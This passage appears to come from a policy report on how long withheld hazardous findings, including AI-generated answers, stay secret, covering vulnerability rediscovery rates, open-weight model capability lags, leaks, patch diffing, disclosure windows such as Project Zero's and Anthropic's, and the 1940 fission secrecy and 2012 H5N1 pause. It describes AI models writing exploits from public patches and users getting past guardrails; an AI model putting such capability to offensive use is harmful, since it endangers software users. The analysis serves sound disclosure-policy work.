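A holder who tells only a few laboratories about a hazard can greatly reduce the chance of a countermeasure by choosing them badly. Suppose that 50 laboratories could each try to develop one, and that each has an independent 4% chance of succeeding within a year. If all 50 know about the hazard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. If the holder tells five of them at random, the chance is about 18%. If the holder has good judgement and picks five laboratories with a 20% chance each, it is 67%. A short list can therefore work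 well when the holder knows the field, but an AI system may produce answers in fields that nobody at the company knows.

The genome is a weaker precedent for publishing a hazard that exists only on a computer. A genome is dual-use, because a well-equipped laboratory can also use it to build the virus. But by 11 January the virus was already spreading from person to person, so instructions for making it gave an attacker very little. Secrecy would have slowed the defenders without slowing the virus. If no one has yet made a pathogen, publishing its genome might cause the outbreak that the vaccine is meant to prevent.

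A holder could try to attract unlisted defenders by describing the hazard in general terms and inviting laboratories to apply for the details, as IBBIS does with the withheld protein data. IBBIS can advertise safely because the patch was released before the paper. If no countermeasure exists yet, the description must be too vague to help attackers, and a cancer company in Mainz may then read it without realising that the holder needs its help.

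## How long a withheld finding stays secret

Each laboratory added to a confidential list makes a countermeasure more likely, but it also adds people who could leak the finding. Attackers can get a withheld finding in three ways. They can rediscover it on their own. They can get it from someone who has it, through theft, carelessness or betrayal. Or they can infer it from what defenders do, for example by studying a patch. If each of these happens at a steady rate and independently of the others, the timing model's λ is the sum of the three rates. Rediscovery is the only one that researchers have measured carefully, and only in software.

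### Two measurements that disagree

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using records that outsiders rarely see, from a private group that develops exploits for customers. More than half of the exploits relied on flaws the public still didn't know about. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

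The same records also support a higher estimate of the yearly risk. Ablon and Bogart calculated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a statistical model with a constant rate of discovery. That average implies a rate of 0.145 a year, so about 13.5% of flaws would become public in the first year, more than twice the better-known figure of 5.7%. The 6.9-year average is based on only 127 of the exploits and leaves out, for example, flaws in products that nobody maintains any more. The 5.7% is a median, which gives little weight to a few bad years. It may therefore be too low an estimate of the chance of losing a secret within a year, even for this one group.

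*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 records of flaws reported to the software's developers, nearly all of them severe, and counted how many had a second report from a different finder. The share was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, it was two flaws out of 57.

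Duplicate reports are easy to miscount. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* reproduces the abstract of the study's first version, which put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. That version had counted some duplicates that Google's testing system generated automatically and some that came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

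Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in who was searching. Ablon and Bogart compared professional exploit developers with the public, and suggest that the two groups look for different flaws using different methods. Herr and colleagues compared people who were all looking for reportable bugs in the same popular programs, sometimes with the same tools. In one of their Chrome examples, Google found a flaw internally on 17 January 2015 and an outside programme reported it on 5 February.

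The studies also covered different lengths of time. Once a flaw is public, nobody has much reason to report it again, so Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the public fix. They would probably have counted more if every flaw had stayed secret for a full year, but not proportionally more, because over 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. Discoveries seem to come in bunches, perhaps because a new tool or a conference talk leads many people to examine the same code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other. Ablon and Bogart's data show a weaker version of this pattern, since a quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, when a constant rate would predict a fifth. A constant λ therefore understates the risk just after a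 discovery and overstates it once the secret has lasted a few months.

Neither study's records include criminals who find a flaw and keep quiet, so the rate of hostile rediscovery could be higher than both estimates. It could also be lower, because most people who find and report flaws don't want to exploit them.

### When everyone searches with the same tools

Both studies predate AI systems that could find flaws by themselves. If overlap depends on how alike the searchers are, AI should increase it, because two people who ask similar models to examine the same program will search more alike than two people with different training and habits. Herr and colleagues made this point about older tools, noting that attackers are more likely to have a tool that is widely available.

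Lbath and colleagues report that the maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, presumably because others will soon find it the same way. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks of one another, and someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. One case can't establish how often separate parties find the same flaw, and this already happened with popular software before AI.

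The public records allow a rougher estimate. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. The number of distinct finders credited in the records was also 2.6 times that of a year earlier. If each old bug became 6 to 11 times as likely to surface, and the same applied to the exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, the mean life of those exploits would fall from 6.9 years to between 7.5 and 14 months. The calculation is crude because only 2% to 3% of the records outside the Linux kernel can be dated, and AI may not have caused the whole increase. But it gives good reason to treat the rates from 2017 as a lower limit for software today.

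A scientific finding should stay secret from human researchers longer than a software flaw would, since Shevlane and Dafoe observe that software flaws are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make. This is less reassuring when an AI system made the discovery. If a model reached a result in an afternoon, a similar model may do the same, even if the work would have taken a laboratory years.

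### How soon another model could give the answer

Withholding an answer that only one AI system can produce may keep it secret only until other systems can produce it too. Lbath and colleagues measured this delay in vulnerability research. After an AI system first found and confirmed real flaws without human help, systems that anyone could sign up for did the same within five months, and open-weight models within about ten. When the researchers required results as reliable as an expert's, the delays were about nine and fourteen months. They treat all these figures as upper limits, because a model may have an ability long before anyone documents it.

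Direct comparisons of the models give shorter lags. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later. Lbath and colleagues also cite 2026 estimates of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate was six to seven months. Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. In Anthropic's comparison of the two on a benchmark of browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

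If one of these lags were the average time to rediscovery, embargoes would protect far less than the human rediscovery rates suggest. The table uses the timing model's fraction (1 − e^(−λC))/(λC), the expected share of an embargo during which attackers still lack the finding.

| Assumption | λ per year | 90 days | Ten months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% of flaws rediscovered a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
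| Mean life of 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.145 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 21.9% a year, the Android figure (Herr and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Eight-month model lag | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Four-month model lag | 3 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The Paraphrase Project worked in private for roughly ten months before it distributed its patch, and five years would be quick for an ordinary new vaccine. A 90-day window does reasonably well in every row of the table. A five-year embargo keeps most of its value at the human rates but loses nearly all of it with a four-month lag, at least when one attacker can do all the harm.

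The last two rows measure the lag between models, which is a poor substitute for measuring rediscovery. The lag shows only when a second model becomes able to do a kind of task. After that, someone must still think of the question, ask it, recognise that the answer is important and want to do harm with it. For an obscure question, that might take decades.

The formula also wrongly spreads the risk over time, because an open-weight model arrives on a particular day. Suppose it arrives exactly four months after the embargo begins and attackers immediately ask it the right question. A 90-day embargo then protects people for its whole length, compared with 71% under the formula, and a ten-month embargo protects them for 40% of its length, compared with 37%. The two calculations agree only for long embargoes, with both giving about 7% for five years.

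In other ways, a lag overestimates how long a finding will stay secret. If the answer came from a system with millions of users, any of them could ask the same question today and might get past the guardrail. A government with its own advanced AI laboratory does not have to wait for anyone to publish weights. These lags also come from computer security, where a model can check its work by running the code, so they are weak evidence for how long a chemical or biological answer that needs a laboratory test would stay secret.

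In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that once one company has built a system with a dangerous ability, the cost of matching it keeps falling, so preventing everyone else from doing so would take ever more intrusive control over computing. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare.

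A buffer and an embargo both allow time for countermeasures, but the length of a buffer depends on competitors' progress rather than the holder's choice, so it can end before anyone is ready. If Toner is right, a rule that withholds an answer until protection is deployed will work reliably only when the protection arrives within the buffer. A buffer of eight months leaves time to write a software patch and probably to install it on most of a large company's machines. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nearly eleven months, would have come too late. Work on slower kinds of protection has to begin before any system reaches the dangerous ability.

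### Leaks

Ablon and Bogart asked several exploit developers how the flaws they had used became known. Most blamed routine code changes and, less often, another researcher's audit. None believed a leak or a customer's use of the exploit was responsible, but they had little way of knowing, because customers don't tell them what they do with an exploit.

The nine exploits that the group had bought from outsiders seem to have stayed secret for less time. Two stopped working when programmers rewrote the code, and the flaws behind the other seven became public after about 17 months on average. The sellers may have sold the same flaws to others or specialised in flaws that are easy to find, but nine cases are too few to tell.

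In the best-known leak of this kind, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017. One tool attacked a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly exploited for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before that tool came out, but many organisations had not installed it. Within another month, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers across the world, including in British hospitals. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had previously found only one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against estimating a rate of rediscovery from so few cases, but the leak apparently exposed most of these flaws at once, before anyone outside the agency had found them.

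Small leak risks add up quickly when many organisations know a secret. If 40 organisations each have a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance that at least one does so in the first year is 33%. This is equivalent to a leak rate of 0.4 a year, nearly seven times the lowest rediscovery rate in the table. The number of recipients can therefore matter more than the difficulty of the science in determining how long a slowly rediscovered finding stays secret.

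Deleting every copy of a hazardous document can end the danger of a leak, but an AI model could still reproduce a withheld answer after every copy is deleted. Anyone who stole the model's weights could recover that answer, along with others that nobody has asked for yet.

### What a countermeasure gives away

An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the patched one to find where the flaw was and often what kind of mistake caused it. The attacker can then test an exploit privately on a copy of the old version. With open-source software, the corrected code is often visible before the update reaches users.

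This comparison used to take a lot of skill. Lbath and colleagues cite tests in which Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser flaws within hours. In another test, GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out.

A fix can remove a flaw without revealing it. Ablon and Bogart describe flaws that disappear unnoticed when programmers rewrite code for other reasons. A small change with a security notice attached reveals much more about a flaw than the same correction inside a large rewrite.

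A vaccine stockpile reveals which pathogen its buyer fears, but it gives away less than a patch does, because it doesn't show how to make or alter the pathogen. Checking a guess also takes laboratory work, whereas an attacker can test a software exploit at home. The hint's value depends on how many possibilities it eliminates. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 equally promising ideas, only one of which is dangerous, and can investigate one a month. Finding the dangerous one takes almost 42 years on average. If news of a stockpile narrows the list to ten, it takes less than six months. But a stockpile of smallpox vaccine eliminates hardly any possibilities, because people already know that smallpox is dangerous.

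Screening rules vary more in how much they reveal. If a government published a list of newly forbidden DNA sequences, an attacker could use it to find dangerous ones. Keeping the list confidential helps, though an attacker could still place orders and see which ones manufacturers refuse. Each attempt costs money and leaves a record with a company that can call the police. A broad rule reveals the least, because flagging anything that resembles a large family of toxins does not identify the toxin that prompted the rule. The Paraphrase Project's patch was closer to a broad rule because it improved the detection of redesigned proteins in general.

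A buyer can also hide one purchase among many, for example by ordering vaccines against twenty agents when only one is a concern. That could mean paying for nineteen vaccines that nobody needs. Respirators and cleaner air don't require these extra purchases, because they don't point to any particular hazard.

Attackers can start inferring the withheld finding from any countermeasure as soon as it ships, before most people have it. The holder should expect λ to jump then. In software the jump can be large enough to effectively end the secrecy, while for a vaccine against a familiar family of viruses it may be negligible.

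### The physicists' silence of 1940

Nuclear physicists tried to withhold hazardous findings at the start of the Second World War. They were not waiting for a countermeasure, so the case is evidence only of how well scientists can keep such secrets and how the secrets get out.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published within weeks. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, urged colleagues to withhold any findings on whether fission releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined, and defeated the agreement on its own by publishing its measurements in *Nature* in March and April. The April paper prompted physicists in Germany to alert their government within days.

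A better-organised attempt followed in 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the US National Research Council to set up a committee on publication. The editors of American journals agreed to consult it before printing papers on fission. The arrangement was voluntary, and it did not stop Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, from publishing a paper in June 1940 that reported element 93, a step towards plutonium. British physicists, who were already working in secret, protested that the paper would help Germany.

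Scientists who withheld their findings during the war could still get credit for them. They submitted their papers to a journal, which recorded the date of receipt and delayed publication until the war was over. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton had submitted in May 1940, arguing that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new nuclear fuel, and the report of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had sent in January 1941. Both appeared with their original dates, and Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. An AI company could similarly promise to protect credit for researchers whose work depends on a withheld answer, which would remove one of their reasons for objecting to the delay.

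In July 1940, about seven weeks after Turner proposed his idea, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Berlin proposed something very similar in a report for the German army. Secrecy seems to have worked better for a measurement by Fermi's group, which found in 1940 that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor and did not publish the result. Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result mattered, because German officials also considered purified graphite too expensive.

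Turner and von Weizsäcker could both reason from published physics, while the graphite result required a difficult experiment that even a good laboratory could get wrong. If this pattern holds generally, the AI answers most likely to be rediscovered are those a model deduced from existing literature, which are probably the majority. Answers that depend on new experimental data would probably stay secret longer.

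Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, leaked details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

The silence also revealed information. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to look for American responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped to make in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb project, so the letter was probably not decisive, but Flerov's inference was correct. He could make it because publication had stopped across a whole field at once. An AI company that withheld one answer among millions would leave no such gap, though it might if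 it suddenly stopped answering questions about an entire subject.

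## How disclosure windows are set and ended

Whoever withholds an answer that a rival AI model may produce within a year needs a rule for when to release it. Users need that rule too, because a delay that nobody has to end is effectively a refusal. Software security has used such rules for about 25 years, but they have become harder to apply now that AI systems report thousands of flaws.

### Three rules for ending a delay

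Suppose an AI company withholds an answer about a pathogen, and vaccine developers expect to need two years. The company could set a fixed deadline and promise to publish after two years, even if the vaccine isn't ready. This rule most benefits the researchers and physicians waiting for the answer, since they know when they will get it and the company can't extend the wait. But if the vaccine takes four years, the hazardous answer will be public for two years before a vaccine is available to the people the pathogen could infect.

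The company could instead promise to publish once the vaccine is in use. This protects people if the vaccine is late, but users wait longer for the answer. If the vaccine's developers run out of money, the answer stays secret permanently without the company breaking its promise, so the rule also suits a company that would rather not publish at all.

Under a renewable hold, the company withholds the answer for six months at a time and must justify each renewal. This lets it respond to news, such as a failed trial or a competitor's release. Whoever reviews the hold decides whether it continues, and a company that reviews its own holds can renew them forever without penalty.

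The rules differ most when nobody acts. Under a fixed deadline, the answer is then published, while a hold that lasts until a condition is met keeps it secret. For a renewable hold, somebody has to decide in advance which of these happens if nobody reviews it. A promise to review the answer in June means little if missing the review has no effect.

### The windows software uses now

Most software organisations use fixed deadlines with a few exceptions. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own.

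| Organisation | Window | Extension | If there is still no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Only in unusual cases | Publishes anyway |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days, if a patch is imminent | Publishes the technical details |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | If the vendor can justify it | Publishes a limited advisory |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 14 days, if the maintainer is making progress | Aims to publish details |

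CERT/CC describes its 45-day disclosure window as a balance between the public's need to know and vendors' need for time. It may publish earlier if attacks have begun, or later if a fix requires changing a technical standard.

Project Zero has revised its disclosure rule several times. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team added the 14-day grace period after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time. In 2020 it began keeping details private for the full 90 days even when a patch came early. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* quotes Google's claim that vendors were by then fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. Under the 2020 rule, users had 80 days to install a patch released on day 10 before the details came out, but only five days if the patch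 was released on day 85. Project Zero hoped this would encourage vendors to patch earlier, but it saw no significant change in how fast they did so.

Google Project Zero therefore changed the rule again in 2021. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patches a vulnerability within 90 days, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details (Willis, 2021). If the vendor needs the grace period, Project Zero still publishes the details on day 120, so a patch released on day 104 leaves users 16 days to install it.

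In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It is mainly meant to alert companies that build the product's code into their own and might otherwise be slow to pick up the fix. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) expresses mixed feelings about the change. Attackers learn little from such a notice about a browser, since they already assume that every browser has undiscovered flaws, but they would learn much more from an equivalent notice about a withheld AI answer.

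The Zero Day Initiative once gave vendors 180 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* says that cutting this to 120 days helped to reduce the time vendors took. For flaws that an earlier patch had failed to remove, it introduced windows of 30 to 90 days instead of giving vendors another 120.

All these windows begin when the finder reports a flaw, but European law has added one that begins with an attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) explains that since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Manufacturers must send a first notice within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. These reports go to officials, so the public may still have to wait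 to learn about the flaw.

### Anthropic's rules for flaws its AI finds

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), last updated on 6 March, is the existing policy closest to a disclosure rule for AI answers. It covers flaws that Anthropic's models find in open-source software and in closed software the company has permission to test. Anthropic aims to publish after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. It may add 14 days if the software's maintainer is making progress and asks for more time.

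If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the window shrinks to seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. This is consistent with the timing model, in which secrecy loses its value as attackers obtain the finding. If a maintainer ignores a report for 30 days, Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish when the original window ends.

After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, which gives maintainers a strong reason to finish on time. A maintainer who releases a patch on day 89 has until about day 134 before attackers can read exactly how the flaw works, while one who has no patch by day 90 may see the details published immediately.

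Anthropic's 45-day window is also an attempt to wait until protection is deployed, which textbook CVD does not do, but it probably covers only part of the deployment. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which half were patched after 27 days when updates installed silently and after 41 days when users had to act. Project Zero's 30-day window and Anthropic's 45-day window would therefore expire with close to half the machines still exposed, and attackers can often reconstruct the flaw from the patch without waiting for disclosure.

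In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, published by the security company VulnCheck, Garrity objects that Anthropic's disclosure policy promises details when a patch is released but also sets a 45-day wait after the patch. Both can be true if the first refers to a basic notice and the second to a full explanation, but the policy doesn't specify what belongs in each. Anthropic can also adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", though it commits to communicating the reason. With enough exceptions, the party withholding the information can keep extending a fixed deadline and reviews its own extensions.

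### Whether deadlines speed up repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to test whether vendors patch flaws faster once they are public. After a flaw became public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high as before. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day, that increase would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

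That is good evidence that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair, but a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication alone. The data also date from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common. The evidence that the threat itself works is mostly circumstantial. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors given 120 days seem to use most of them. This fits the initiative's claim that a shorter window brought faster fixes, although vendors might have sped up during those years anyway.

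The threat of publication works much less well on people who lack the means to respond. Project Zero and Anthropic both set a 90-day window. In figures collected by Lbath and colleagues, vendors had fixed 93% of the flaws Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside security firm checked first, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in some ways, because about two thirds of its reports had gone out since June and the two programmes' reports differ in severity and reliability. But most of Project Zero's reports go to large companies with paid security teams, which can move engineers from other projects to work on a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and the threat of publication doesn't give them more free time.

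A scientific hazard may have no owner, and the people working on protection may already be going as fast as they can. A deadline might persuade a DNA manufacturer to update its screening software, or a government to release money for a vaccine, but it won't shorten the time that doctors must watch trial volunteers for side effects. So a holder should set firm deadlines for the defenders who can respond to them, and choose its own publication date by estimating how long the secret will last. The 90-day window used for software would be arbitrary here, since it reflects what software vendors can usually manage.

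### More reports than anyone can fix

Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and the company knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. Its models have found more flaws than these figures show, because people have to check most findings before reporting them.

Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in a year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, counting duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. About 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported, and some confirmed flaws were also waiting because nobody had found time to report them.

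The disclosure window starts only when the maintainer gets a report, so findings still waiting to be reported are under an embargo with no end date. Anthropic has a good reason for holding them. It has promised in its policy to pace reports so that maintainers can cope, and sending a volunteer 500 unverified reports in one morning would not help. An AI company would also leave part of the delay without a deadline if it counted the age of a withheld answer from the day it told a defender instead of the day its system produced the answer.

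Garrity's main complaint was that Anthropic had missed its own deadlines. When he wrote, around June 2026, ten findings were more than 90 days old and still undisclosed, and another 168 would reach that age within a month. Anthropic's public ledger, where it commits to each finding in advance, had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since it launched nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity also noticed that the ledger omitted the one numbered flaw Anthropic had publicised when announcing Mythos Preview.

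Much of this is out of date. The missing flaw is now on the list, and the page shows more than 90 public identifiers from the CVE system, the standard catalogue of software flaws, where Garrity counted 14, so the ledger is clearly in use. By November, all 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported when Garrity wrote were past the 90-day window, even with a 14-day extension. But many flaws never get a CVE identifier, and Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, so the number of identifiers doesn't show whether Anthropic published the other findings on time.

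Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out its backlog at the pace of its first two months. Since then, Anthropic has reported roughly 3,500 more flaws, while its models have produced almost 15,000 more candidates.

### A queue that a deadline cannot shorten

The queueing model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* also describes where the reports come from. A system contains a pool of undiscovered flaws, and programmers keep adding new ones. People find a certain share of the pool each month, and AI multiplies that share by a factor k. The findings worth acting on join the repair queue. Writing U for the undiscovered flaws, s for the monthly share found without AI, θ for the share of findings worth acting on and r for the team's monthly capacity, the backlog changes each month by

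θksU − r

Suppose a product has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, its programmers add ten a month, and people find 1% of the pool a month. The pool stays the same size, and a team that can repair 12 flaws a month keeps up. If AI makes the search eight times as productive, and every finding is worth acting on, the team gets 80 reports in the first month. Within about two weeks, new reports face a three-month wait. From then on, every flaw would miss a 90-day deadline, even with the team working at full capacity.

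The surge in discoveries is temporary, because as AI finds the existing flaws, fewer remain, and discoveries fall back towards the ten new flaws that programmers add each month. In the long run, faster searching doesn't increase the number of flaws to fix. But the team can spare only two repairs a month for the backlog, so clearing it would take about 36 years. If the team doubled its capacity to 24 repairs a month, it would clear the backlog in about five years.

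Two further effects in the model make a backlog more dangerous. An overloaded team gets worse at picking out urgent reports, so a severe flaw may wait behind a trivial one. AI may also help attackers write exploits faster. If a repair takes 90 days, cutting the time attackers need to build an exploit from 60 days to 20 increases users' exposure from 30 days to 70.

The paper simulated 260 connected systems to see how attacks might spread. None of the numbers came from real organisations, so the simulation shows how the assumptions work together and can't predict actual harm. One of the paper's conclusions conflicts with its results. The paper says that in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, weakening the links between systems can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair does. But in its test of such a network, the risk score, where lower is better, was 0.66 when repair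 capacity doubled and 0.83 when the links were 60% weaker.

There is little sign so far that AI has lengthened the wait in ordinary CVD. Chrome's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, against 44 in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. For reports that credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. The Zero Day Initiative's latest median was 148 days, the highest in the series and well beyond its deadline, but it covers only 28 flaws over six weeks. All these medians count only fixed flaws, so a team's median can stay low even if it leaves most flaws unfixed.

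### How quickly attacks begin

Data from the Zero Day Clock, a widely quoted website, suggest that disclosure windows may soon be pointless. The site measures the time between publication of a flaw's CVE record and evidence of an attack. Its *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018, 68 days for 2021, about five days for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 19% to 54%. Mayoral-Vilches cites these numbers to argue that manufacturers can no longer patch flaws before attackers exploit them.

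Lbath and colleagues found no such collapse. They studied flaws that joined the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median delay was two to five days, and 24% to 30% of these flaws were on the list by the day the record appeared. Neither figure showed a trend.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how long each study tracked flaws. The Zero Day Clock includes a 2018 flaw that attackers first used in 2024, but it can't yet include a 2025 flaw that they will first use in 2031. Suppose that of every 100 flaws attackers eventually exploit, they first use 40 within a week of disclosure and ten in each of the next six years. After seven years, the data would show a median of about one year. After only one year, the data would include just 50 attacks, 40 of them from the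 first week, so the median would be less than a week. The median for newer flaws would therefore appear to fall sharply even though attackers had not changed their behavior.

Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* described a chart with the same problem. On it, none of the current year's flaws remained unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of the previous year's. But the chart includes only flaws that attackers have exploited, and in a year that is a few months old, all of those attacks must have come within a few months.

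The older figures also have a problem, because CISA started its list in November 2021. A flaw published in mid-2018 could not appear on it until more than three years later, even if attacks began the next day. The Zero Day Clock partly corrects for this by using the dates when exploit code appeared, but it therefore measures different events in different years. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that the site has given two definitions of its measure, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with an available exploit.

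Jericho also objects to using CVE dates, since a record can appear long after the flaw became public. If the public learns of a flaw in January, attacks start in February and the record appears in March, the site counts the flaw as attacked before disclosure. For 2024 the site counted 320 flaws as attacked before disclosure, while the commercial database Jericho works on counted 89. Jericho has an interest in promoting that database, but the objection is sound. It also applies to Lbath and colleagues' figures, which start from the CVE record too.

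Lbath and colleagues treat each year alike, which makes their comparison more trustworthy but could miss a real change. If attackers once took two years to exploit certain flaws and now take three days, those flaws would enter the 90-day group, and the group's median might hardly move. A better test would be the share of all published flaws that attackers exploit within, say, 30 days.

Other evidence is mixed. Lbath and colleagues report that the average time from patch to first attack, as measured by the security company Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first attack came, on average, seven days before the patch. VulnCheck, which supplies much of the Zero Day Clock's data, found no rise in the share of flaws attacked on or before the day they were disclosed.

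Attackers were often quick to exploit flaws before AI, and there is no good evidence yet that AI has made them much faster in practice. This supports keeping the usual disclosure windows for now, but not lengthening them, because about a quarter of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities were already being exploited when their records were published.

### The sixty-day pause that lasted a year

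On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. The two teams behind the disputed 2011 papers, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced strains that could spread between ferrets. The researchers paused to explain the value of the work and to give governments time to decide how to regulate it, not to wait for a vaccine.

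Separately, the US biosecurity advisory board had asked *Science* and *Nature* in December 2011 to print the papers' general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the government created a way for legitimate researchers to get the missing parts. That proved difficult because health laboratories in many countries had a reasonable claim to the details, and export controls and freedom-of-information law complicated sharing them selectively. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, so it was unclear how much the journals could still keep secret.

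In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They also supported extending the pause but set no new end date. In March the advisory board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

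The pause in experiments lasted about six times as long as announced, ending on 23 January 2013. The researchers then declared that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, still had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.

The extension was reasonable because governments needed more than 60 days for the work the pause was meant to allow. But the 60-day limit had no force, and the pause continued until the researchers who had imposed it decided that its aims had been met. The papers came out sooner because people outside the two teams had to decide what to do with them and could change their minds after seeing new evidence. A later US pause on funding for similar experiments had no end date and was to last until a new review policy was adopted. It began in October 2014 and lasted more than three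 years.

### What should happen when a hold expires

The holder of a scientific answer could set review dates and a consequence for missing them. If the answer describes a flaw in a web server, the consequence can be publication, as it is for Project Zero. If the answer could help someone start a pandemic, publishing it because of a missed review would be reckless, so the decision could pass to an outside panel instead. The panel would see the answer and the holder's reasons for withholding it, and could order the answer released, shared with more defenders, or held for another fixed period.

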